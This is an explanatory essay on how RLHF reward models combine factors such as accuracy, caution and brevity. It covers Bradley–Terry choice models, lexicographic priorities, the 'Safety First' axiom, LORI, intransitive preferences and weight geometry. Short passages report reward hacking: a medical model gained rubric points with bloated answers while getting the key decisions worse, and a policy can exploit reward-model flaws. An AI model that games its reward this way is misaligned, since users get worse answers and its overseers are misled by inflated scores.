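# Learning preferences from rankings and ties: what rankings of reward factors can express, and how reward models are personalised

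## Reward factors, weights and annotators' comparisons

A reward model gives an AI system's response a numerical score. Developers train it on people's judgements of which responses are better, then use its scores to train the system further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as a way to approach problems that are hard to specify, where nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like but people can recognise one.

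An annotator is a person who compares, ranks or rates responses to produce training data. Annotators usually consider several qualities at once. One response may be more accurate, while another warns of a risk or takes less time to read. Qualities like accuracy, caution and brevity are called reward factors, and a reward model combines them into a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the book, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the factors that go into this number. A factor's weight is how much one unit of it adds to a person's overall reward. People can agree on the factors but weight them differently.

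The word "ranking" can refer to an ordering of responses or of reward factors. Annotators usually give a response ranking, which means they read two or more answers to the same prompt and order them from best to worst. With two answers, this is a pairwise comparison. A developer can also ask people for a factor ranking, for instance whether accuracy matters more to them than brevity, and they can give one without reading any responses. The public PRISM dataset contains something close to both from the same people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 PRISM participants who first rated how important attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them, on scales from 0 to 100, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Both sets are ratings, but an order can be derived from each.

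This distinction raises two questions. If a person states only the order of their factors, which choices between responses does that order determine? And if a developer has only a person's rankings of responses, how much can the developer infer about the person's weights?

### Training a reward model and using its score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later accounts mostly follow. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text, to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Datasets have grown a great deal since. Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent open reward model,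 was trained on 26 million preference pairs, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026).

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, the response's score. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the one they rejected, without a correct score for either, and training adjusts the network so that the chosen response gets the higher score. Some annotators also record how much better the chosen response is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard that and keep only which response they preferred. Llama 2 was an exception because its training included a term for the size of the preference. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

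Once the reward model exists, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. There is a brake on this. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, the language model (the policy, $\pi$) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

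where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, typically the one that only imitated the contractors. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the brake. Without it, the policy may find responses that score well because of a flaw in the reward model and not because anybody would like them. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, but it keeps the same assumption about how comparisons depend on rewards.

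A kind of factor ranking can enter this process through the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The contractors ranked responses both times, while the researchers set the order of the factors. That order could affect the reward model only by changing which responses won.

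### Factor scores and the weighted sum

A factor score is a number for how far a response has a given quality. If there are $K$ factors, and response $y$ has scores $s_1(y), \dots, s_K(y)$, then for a person with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ the weighted-sum reward is

$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(y).$$

Suppose someone asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and three responses come back. Response P has the right figure, but it rambles and carries no warning about food poisoning. Response Q has the wrong figure, but it is short and advises throwing the rice out when in doubt. Response R has the same error and the same advice as Q, at great length. All-or-nothing scores keep the arithmetic easy:

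| Response | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cy, agree on these scores. They differ in their weights, which sum to 1 for each person:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Cy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For Ana, response P is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6, and response Q is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, so she prefers P by 0.2.

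Ana's weights give exchange rates between the factors as well as their order. To her, one unit of accuracy is worth two units of caution or six of brevity, and a ranking of the factors alone omits these rates. The rates also depend on the units. If brevity ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight on it would have to fall to 0.01 to describe the same preferences. So, as a claim about weights, "accuracy matters more than brevity" has a definite meaning only once the scales are fixed. In the example, every factor runs from 0 to 1.

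Adding things up is a substantive assumption too. Enough caution and brevity can make up for an error, if the weights allow it. The clearest evidence of what this can do comes from training with rubrics, where developers write the factors down as a checklist and an AI judge marks each response against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, the items carry labels such as "essential", "important" and "optional", along with a weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes what happened when a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with the usual weighted sum as its reward. Its score on the kind of checklist that it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Faced with the five words "My baby has a fever", the trained model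 produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. It had learned to collect easy points. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but grouped them so that a group counted only if all its members held, about a third of the loss came back, and shortening the answers recovered almost none of it. So the sum was part of the trouble, though apparently not all of it. (An AI judge, not a clinician, did the marking.)

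A reward model trained on comparisons has no such checklist, but its last layer often computes a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues write the score as $\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the network's internal description of the prompt and response, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that description has 4,096 entries, none of them labelled with a name like "caution". The example with three named factors is simpler but has the same form.

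### From rewards to choices: the Bradley–Terry model

Real annotators are not as tidy as the arithmetic. In the OpenAI project the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a person may well answer the same question differently on another day. Reward modelling therefore treats a choice as a matter of probability. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and long served to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

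$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[\,r(y_1) - r(y_2)\,]}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The multiplier $\beta$ is the choice sharpness. When it is zero, the annotator is equally likely to choose either response, and as it grows, she chooses the one with the higher reward more often. If Ana's sharpness is 10 and her margin between P and Q is 0.2, the exponent is −2 and she chooses P with probability of about 0.88. Over a hundred such comparisons, she would choose Q about twelve times, with no change in what she cares about.

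The randomness can be interpreted in more than one way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from an annotator who always picks the response that seems better, but who judges each response by its true value plus a personal bias. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, then choices across annotators follow Bradley–Terry. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model instead. The logistic version is popular because it is convenient and fits data better, not because of any theory of how people read. The paper also notes that the same formula follows if the values are fixed and the comparison is random, and this interpretation fits Ana here.

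Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The training loss for each comparison is $-\log \Pr(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. At Ana's actual weights, the loss is about 0.13 if she chooses P and about 2.13 if she chooses Q, so a surprising choice changes the estimate much more than an expected one. When the reward is a weighted sum, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' factor scores, which are (1, −1, −1) for P against Q.

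The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves Ana's probability of choosing P at 0.88. The raw output of a reward model therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers had an average reward of zero before reinforcement learning began. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends that developers test a reward model on comparisons that were not in its training data and on the behaviour it leads to, and that they not interpret its score as an absolute measure of quality.

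The same property limits what a developer can learn from one comparison. If two responses have the same score on a factor, that factor cancels out and the choice gives no information about its weight. P and Q differ on all three factors, but Ana's choice between them gives information only about her weight on accuracy minus the sum of her weights on caution and brevity. To learn the three weights separately, a developer needs comparisons between responses that differ in other ways.

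The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary, because sharpness and reward appear only as a product. Ana, with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a sharpness of 10, has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights (6, 3, 1) and a sharpness of 1. Most reward models have no separate sharpness $\beta$ and include it in the scale of the rewards. Making each person's weights sum to 1 separates what they care about from how consistently they choose.

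Reward models also need factors, named or not, for statistical reasons. When Sun and colleagues wrote, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million contests, which is more than enough to give each model its own score. But in reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response only once, with one other response, so $N$ responses yield $N/2$ comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate reward for each response, and separate rewards would give no way to score a response that nobody has compared yet. A reward model therefore has to estimate rewards from features that many responses share.

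The Plackett–Luce model handles longer rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r(y)}$, then picks the best of those left in the same way until all are ranked. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses it for experts who rank the movements of robots. Many developers instead break a long ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, so a ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together. Both methods require the annotator to put one response above another every time. A model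 with a third outcome, as in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), lets the annotator declare a tie.

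## A factor ranking read as strict priority

Suppose Ana tells a developer only that accuracy matters most to her, caution second and brevity third. The developer can turn this order into choices by treating it as strict priority. Of two responses, the more accurate one wins. Caution counts only if the accuracy scores are equal, and brevity only if the caution scores are equal as well. This is the lexicographic rule, and the name comes from dictionaries, which order words by the first letter at which they differ. Formally, response $y$ beats response $y'$ if, for some factor $k$,

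$$s_1(y)=s_1(y'),\;\dots,\;s_{k-1}(y)=s_{k-1}(y') \quad\text{and}\quad s_k(y)>s_k(y').$$

For the rice question, the rule puts P first because only P has the right figure, and Q above R because those two differ only in brevity. Two responses tie only if they have the same score on every factor, so the ranking decides every other comparison. No other reading of a strict ranking does this without adding numbers that Ana never gave. If the developer assumes a weighted sum instead, the order of the factors doesn't determine whether P or Q scores higher. Ben ranks the factors as Ana does, but he prefers Q, by 0.55 to 0.45.

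### Weights that imitate the rule

A weighted sum sometimes gives the same choices as the lexicographic rule. When each of the three factors scores either 0 or 1, the weights 4, 2 and 1 achieve this. The reward is then the response's three scores read as a binary number, so P (100) gets 4, Q (011) gets 3 and R (010) gets 2. The eight possible score patterns get rewards from 0 to 7, which rank them in the same order as the rule.

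This works because each weight exceeds the sum of all later ones, so a response that is ahead on one factor stays ahead even if it lacks every later factor. The condition is also necessary. If a weight is no larger than the sum of the later ones, a response with only that factor cannot beat a response with all the later factors, even though it should under the rule. Ana's weights meet the condition, since 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.1 and 0.3 is more than 0.1. Ben's do not, because his first weight, 0.45, is less than 0.35 + 0.20.

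Strict priority is harder to satisfy when factors are scored on finer scales. If each factor has five levels, a single step on accuracy has to outweigh the full range of caution and brevity together, so the weights become 25, 5 and 1. In general, the weights are powers of $L$ when each factor has $L$ levels. A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 levels, so the weights are 10,201, 101 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give brevity a weight of about 0.0001.

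Ana fails this stricter test. A response with an accuracy of 0.6 and nothing else is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to her, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 and full caution is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60. She prefers the second, but the rule puts the first ahead. A single intermediate level is enough to make her fail, because full accuracy alone is worth 0.6 and half accuracy with full caution and brevity is worth 0.7. So whether Ana appears to have strict priorities depends on how finely the developer scores the responses, even though her weights stay the same.

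### Why no single reward works on continuous scores

If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, two responses can differ in accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount, so no fixed weights can guarantee that accuracy always takes priority. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula, not even a large neural network, can turn the factor scores into one number that always agrees with the rule. The argument needs only two factors. It assumes that accuracy can take every real value from 0 to 1, that caution breaks ties at each of those values, and that the reward $r$ is a real number that is higher for one response than for another exactly when the rule puts it ahead.

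1. Fix the accuracy at some value $a$. Full caution beats no caution, so $r(a,1) > r(a,0)$, and there is a gap between these two points on the number line.
2. Now take a higher accuracy $b$. Even without caution, the response beats everything at accuracy $a$, so $r(b,0) > r(a,1)$. The gap for $b$ therefore lies wholly above the gap for $a$, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Between any two real numbers there is a fraction. Each gap contains at least one, and gaps that do not overlap contain different ones.
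4. Every accuracy value now has a fraction of its own. But the fractions can form a list, with a first, a second and so on, and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. There are too few fractions to go round, so $r$ cannot exist.

The argument does not hold if accuracy has only finitely many levels, which is why 25, 5 and 1 could succeed. It also does not hold if rewards need not be real numbers. Rizza, for example, studies utility functions with values outside the real numbers and obtains a large family of simple ones for the lexicographic ordering of the plane. Computers store a finite number of digits, so some reward function exists for any actual system. But with accuracy stored to six decimal places, the whole effect of caution would have to fit between two neighbouring accuracy values, a millionth of the scale apart, and a trained network is unlikely to learn that from noisy comparisons.

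Strict priority violates continuity. When accuracy ranks above caution, a response with an accuracy of 0.5 and no caution loses to one with the same accuracy and full caution, but it wins if its accuracy rises by any amount, however small.

The form of continuity that matters in reinforcement learning is a second one, which applies to choices under uncertainty. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined what conditions a goal must meet for an agent to be able to pursue it by maximising a single expected reward. They start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into both options, in the same proportion,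 does not change the preference between them. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A utility function whose expected value reproduces the preferences exists if and only if all four axioms hold.

P, Q and R are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to Ana, so she is indifferent between getting Q for certain and a gamble that yields P one time in three and R otherwise. Under strict priority on expected scores, no chance of P would make the gamble and Q equally good. Even a one-in-a-million chance of P, with R the rest of the time, has a higher expected accuracy than Q, so the gamble ranks above Q. If the chance is exactly zero, the gamble is just R, which ranks below Q.

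### Rewards with several coordinates

Hausner proved in 1954 that, even without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms have an expected utility function, whose values are lists of numbers compared lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation. For strict priority in the rice example, the list is the expected accuracy, caution and brevity, in that order.

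The list is not unique. As with a single reward, one can rescale it or add a constant without changing any choice. One can also add any multiple of an earlier coordinate to a later one. If accuracy comes first and caution second, replacing caution with caution plus five times accuracy changes no choice, because caution matters only between options that are equally accurate. The choices of someone with strict priorities therefore don't determine an exchange rate between accuracy and caution.

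Hausner's theorem leaves open how many coordinates the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, found a condition under which the answer is two. They call it "Safety First". It posits an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it:

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon>0 \text{ and all safe lotteries } p, q.$$

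Suppose that the safe outcomes are not all equally good, that continuity still holds among them, and that the other three axioms hold throughout. Then a safe outcome $o$ has utility $(0, u(o))$ and the unsafe one has $(-1, 0)$. The first coordinate of the expected utility is the probability of safety minus 1, so the agent compares probabilities of safety first and considers the expected second coordinate only if those probabilities are equal. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had already proved a similar theorem for single decisions, with continuity on one set of outcomes and an incommensurable preference outside it, so the newer part of the 2025 work is the extension to decisions over time.

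That extension uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which each action leads with certain probabilities to a new state. It needs one more axiom, memorylessness: either past events leave preferences about the future unchanged, or an event ends matters and nothing after it counts. For a safe event $e$ that does not end matters, followed by a continuation $\tau$, the utility is then

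$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big),$$

where $r(e)$ is an ordinary reward and $\gamma(e)$ is a positive multiplier on what comes later. The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the continuation is safe. If that is 0.9, a reward of 10 now adds 9 to the second coordinate. In the general case, with $d$ coordinates, the rewards are lists of $d$ numbers and the multiplier is a matrix that lets earlier coordinates feed into later ones and never the reverse.

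Shakerinava and colleagues compare these lexicographic decision processes with constrained ones, where the agent maximises one reward subject to a limit on the expected value of another, such as risk. For example, if the limit on accident risk is 5% and the agent can take a dull route with no risk or a rewarding one with a 10% risk, the constrained agent does best by tossing a coin between them, which gives a risk of exactly 5%. The lexicographic agent always takes the dull route. In a finite lexicographic process whose multipliers on each coordinate are below 1, some fixed, deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. In a constrained process, the agent may have to randomise, and the best fixed policy may depend on where it starts. The difference arises because constraints violate independence as well as continuity.

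A large enough penalty for risk can still reproduce the lexicographic agent's choices if there are finitely many policies, for the same reason that 4, 2 and 1 worked. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### Inferring priorities from comparisons

All of this takes the priorities as given. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents LORI, a method that tries to recover them from observed choices. Earlier methods for lexicographic preferences mostly took a list of attributes and worked out their order, while LORI learns both the reward functions and their order.

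It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a threshold for each reward function. For the function $r_i$, with choice sharpness $\beta_i$ and threshold $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that $y$ is significantly better than $y'$ is

$$\Pr(y \succ_i y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_i\,[\,r_i(y)-r_i(y')-\varepsilon_i\,]}}.$$

The probability that it is significantly worse has the same form with the two alternatives swapped, and whatever remains is the probability of no significant difference, written $y \equiv_i y'$. The model then goes down the list:

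$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sum_{i} \Pr(y \succ_i y') \prod_{j<i} \Pr(y \equiv_j y').$$

With a single reward function and a threshold of zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Suppose instead that there are two reward functions, accuracy first and caution second, each with a threshold of 0.1 and a sharpness of 40. One response has an accuracy of 0.60 and no caution, and another has an accuracy of 0.55 and full caution. The difference in accuracy is below the threshold, so it counts as insignificant with a probability of about 0.88. The decision then passes to caution, where the second response almost surely wins. The first response therefore wins about 12% of the time, whereas under the strict rule it would always win.

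Hüyük and colleagues first fitted the model to simulated cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at five or more and, once that was met, to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, against 89.1% for a method with a single reward function. Treatment policies trained on LORI's rewards beat the clinicians' own in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for the single reward and 75.1% for the best possible policy. These gains are modest, and LORI's accuracy had a standard error or spread of 2.7 points over only five runs. The gains are also to be expected, because the researchers generated the comparisons from the same model that LORI fits. LORI's lead narrowed when a single reward generated the data instead.

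The second application used real decisions about allocating donor livers in the United States in 2019, covering 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and about 2.45 million implied preferences. The two factors, both measured in days, were benefit (how much life a patient would gain from the organ) and need (how soon the patient would die without one). The single-reward method found a constant exchange rate, at which a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI's first priority was almost entirely need, and its second was benefit. With its threshold, once two patients differed in need by more than about 65 days, practically no amount of benefit could make up for the difference.

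That result makes sense for the American system, which offers livers according to a score of how sick patients are and lets clinicians decline an offer in the hope of a better match. But the study recovered a priority that an institution had written into its procedure. The data do not show that the people involved would order need and benefit this way if the choice were theirs.

Later work on language models also imposes such an order outright. *SPA (2025)* puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness, so it aims to choose the most helpful model among those that are as harmless as possible. Filtering candidate models one objective at a time would follow this rule exactly, but it takes too much computation for fine-tuning. *SPA* therefore builds pairs of responses that reflect the priority and trains on them by direct preference optimisation or a similar method. This training still assumes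 one number per response, so it can only approximate the rule when qualities are finely graded. Only the ideal procedure guarantees that a gain in helpfulness never reduces harmlessness.

### Thresholds and circular choices

LORI's thresholds look like a harmless concession to realism, but they can make choices go round in a circle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described the problem with an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience. Since test scores are unreliable, the employer ignores small differences in IQ and takes the more experienced candidate in those cases. Tversky called the resulting pattern a lexicographic semiorder. It works the same way for responses. Let a difference in accuracy count only if it exceeds 0.15, and take three responses:

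| Response | Accuracy | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first beats the second and the second beats the third, both on caution. But the third beats the first because it is 0.2 more accurate. No reward function can represent this cycle, because the first would need a higher reward than the second, the second a higher reward than the third, and the third a higher reward than the first. Hüyük and colleagues point out that their model can produce such cycles, which is another reason it needs more than one reward function.

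Tversky also looked for people who choose like this. He offered students five gambles, labelled *a* to *e*, that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors on a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked much alike. Eighteen students came to a first session, and the eight whose choices suggested a cycle returned for five weekly sessions, in which they judged every pair twenty times. Six of the eight showed some violation of transitivity, which was statistically significant for five. One participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%. Another participant described the threshold rule almost perfectly in an interview afterwards and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

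Tversky selected these participants for showing the pattern, so the experiment cannot show how common it is. Researchers have disputed ever since whether it shows intransitive preferences at all. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, attribute the dispute to his statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined his data and those from more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

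However, a person whose order changes from day to day can produce a cycle in the averages while being transitive on each day. Any one transitive order can satisfy at most four of the five statements "*a* over *b*", "*b* over *c*", "*c* over *d*", "*d* over *e*" and "*e* over *a*", so such a person's five proportions can add up to at most 4. For the participant above they add up to 4.10, an excess of two choices in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Tversky's argument that thresholds *can* produce cycles holds, since it is simple arithmetic, but the evidence that people actually have such preferences is much weaker.

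### What strict priority costs

Strict priority is attractive because some losses should not be offset by gains on other factors. The weighted sum in the medical training run described earlier rewarded easy points over key decisions. Under strict priority, no amount of brevity or friendly tone can make up for an error. Shakerinava and colleagues have a more serious use in mind, such as keeping an AI system confined to a closed test environment whatever it might achieve outside.

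But the same property makes the rule absurd when accuracy scores are close. A response with an accuracy of 0.501 and no warning about food poisoning ranks above one with 0.500 and an excellent warning. Hardly anyone who ranks accuracy first intends this. Two continuous scores are also almost never exactly equal, so caution and brevity would almost never affect which response is preferred.

Measurement error makes this worse. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, study how many noisy measurements it takes to find the best of several options. For two options and a lexicographic order, the number in their formula grows with the inverse square of the gap on the first objective. A gap of 0.01 in accuracy therefore needs a hundred times as many measurements as a gap of 0.1, and the developer would be taking them to detect a difference nobody cares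 about.

Thresholds fix the absurdity at the risk of cycles. A ceiling is safer. The simulated clinicians gave no credit for a white blood cell count above five, so all patients above that level tied on the first objective and the size of the tumour decided between them. This can never produce a cycle, because each patient still gets a fixed pair of numbers. The price is that somebody has to choose the ceiling, and a ranking of factors contains no information about where it should be. (There are also orderings between strict priority and equal weights, which need other information again.)

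The same problem arises even with an all-or-nothing factor if its outcome is uncertain. Suppose a developer treats food poisoning as the infinitely bad outcome in "Safety First". Almost any advice about leftover rice carries some risk, and the risks are rarely identical, so the assistant would have to give the advice with the lowest risk, even if the difference were one in a billion. It would presumably tell everyone to throw the rice out. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

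Strict priority therefore makes most sense for a few conditions that a developer has decided to impose and that a response clearly meets or fails. It is a poor default for interpreting a person's ranking. Ben ranked accuracy first but would still choose the short, cautious answer with the wrong figure, and the developer couldn't tell that from his ranking.

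## Annotators with the same ranking and different weights

Ana and Ben rank the three factors in the same order, but she prefers P by 0.6 to 0.4 and he prefers Q by 0.55 to 0.45. P scores only on accuracy and Q scores on the other two factors, so a person whose weights sum to 1 prefers P exactly when their weight on accuracy is more than one half. If a person ranks accuracy first of the three, we know only that this weight is more than one third.

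Ana and Ben also differ in comparison data. If Ben's choice sharpness is 10, like Ana's, he chooses P about 27% of the time, compared with 88% for Ana. A developer who shows both of them P and Q a few times therefore learns something that their factor rankings leave out.

### The weight triangle

Any three weights that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. At each corner one factor has all the weight, and at the centre each factor has a third. Two of the factors have equal weight along each of three straight lines through the centre. These lines cut the triangle into six smaller triangles of equal area, one for each strict ranking. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) uses the same geometry to study probability, with any number of elementary events in place of the factors and the events' probabilities,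 which also sum to 1, in place of the weights.

The small triangle for Ana and Ben's ranking has three corners:

- (1, 0, 0), where only accuracy counts
- (1/2, 1/2, 0), where accuracy and caution count equally
- (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three factors count equally

Weights are compatible with the ranking if they put the factors in the stated order, and every compatible set of weights is a mixture of these corners. Ana's weights are 0.3 of the first corner, 0.4 of the second and 0.3 of the third. Ben's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so his weights are much closer to equal. Cy gives accuracy and caution 0.4 each, which is on the boundary between this small triangle and the one for people who put caution first.

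### Comparisons that the ranking settles

Some comparisons come out the same way everywhere in the small triangle, and a simple test finds them. Number the factors from the most important down, and let $D_k$ be the lead of response $y$ over response $y'$ on the first $k$ factors added together. The difference in reward is then

$$r(y)-r(y') = (w_1-w_2)D_1 + (w_2-w_3)D_2 + \dots + w_K D_K.$$

Under a strict ranking with positive weights, every multiplier in this sum is positive. So if $y$ is never behind on a running total and is ahead on at least one, everyone with that ranking prefers it. Conversely, if $y$ is behind after $k$ factors, someone with the same ranking who spreads nearly all their weight almost evenly over those $k$ factors prefers the alternative.

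The running totals for the rice question are:

| Response | Accuracy | Accuracy + caution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P is ahead of R on the first total and equal on the others, so everyone with Ana and Ben's ranking prefers P to R, even though R has the warning. They also all prefer Q to R. But P is ahead of Q on the first total and behind on the last, so the ranking doesn't determine which of the two they prefer.

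The test also works on finer scales. A response with scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 has running totals of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.7, while one that scores 0.5 on every factor has running totals of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The first response's totals are all higher, so everyone with this ranking prefers it, although it is less cautious.

*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (Corrente, Greco and Zappalà, 2024) calls a preference necessary if it holds for all compatible ways of valuing the options, and possible if it holds for at least one. The preference for P over R is necessary, while the preferences for P over Q and for Q over P are each only possible.

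### How many orderings fit one ranking

When each factor is either fully present or absent, a response is a set of factors. Factors that two responses share cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the factors they don't share. With three factors, the ranking settles every comparison except the one between the top-ranked factor and the other two together. The eight possible responses therefore have two possible complete orderings, depending on which side of that comparison an annotator prefers.

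With four factors, six comparisons are open. Six yes-or-no answers could combine in 64 ways, but most of the combinations contradict one another and only 14 are possible. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System $B_n$*, counted the orderings for up to seven factors. An ordering counts as consistent if any set of factors is better than none, and if adding the same factor to both sides of a comparison never changes which side is better. It is coherent if some set of weights produces it. For one strict ranking of the factors, the numbers are:

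| Factors | Coherent orderings | Consistent orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 516 | 546 |
| 6 | 124,187 | 169,444 |
| 7 | 214,580,603 | 560,043,206 |

The lexicographic rule gives only one of the coherent orderings in each row. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of candidate orderings, so a developer who already knows a person's ranking of six factors may still need 17 more answers to find that person's ordering. With seven factors, the developer may need 28. Both figures assume that the person never answers at random.

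From five factors on, the last two columns differ, because some consistent orderings fit no weights at all. Bruno de Finetti asked in 1951 whether such orderings exist, and Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that they do. Maclagan gives an example with five unnamed factors. Call them accuracy, caution, clarity, tone and brevity, from most to least important, and suppose that an annotator makes these four judgements:

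1. Tone and brevity together beat caution.
2. Caution and brevity beat clarity and tone.
3. Caution and tone beat accuracy and brevity.
4. Accuracy and clarity beat caution, tone and brevity.

Across the four winning sides, caution, tone and brevity each appear twice, and accuracy and clarity each appear once. The losing sides contain the same factors the same number of times. No weights can produce these four judgements, because adding the judgements up would make a total greater than itself. Yet none of the judgements looks strange, and the annotator can answer every other comparison consistently with them. Chevyrev and colleagues restate the general result that a consistent ordering fits some weights if and only if no collection of its comparisons balances in this way.

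These orderings make up about 5% of the consistent ones for five factors, 27% for six and 62% for seven. There is no reason to think that people are spread evenly over the orderings, so the share of people without weights may differ from these percentages. The error from fitting weights anyway may also be small. In the example, reversing the first judgement is enough for the weights 22, 20, 16, 10 and 7 to fit all the judgements. But Maclagan found an ordering of six factors for which no single reversal is enough.

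### Weights computed from the ranking alone

A developer who has only a ranking can still choose one set of weights to stand for it, and a common choice is the centre of the small triangle. Wang (2024), in *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information*, gives the rationale: the true weights could be anywhere that the ranking allows, so the centre is the natural stand-in. These are called rank-order centroid weights. With $K$ factors, the one in place $r$ gets

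$$w_r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=r}^{K}\frac{1}{t}.$$
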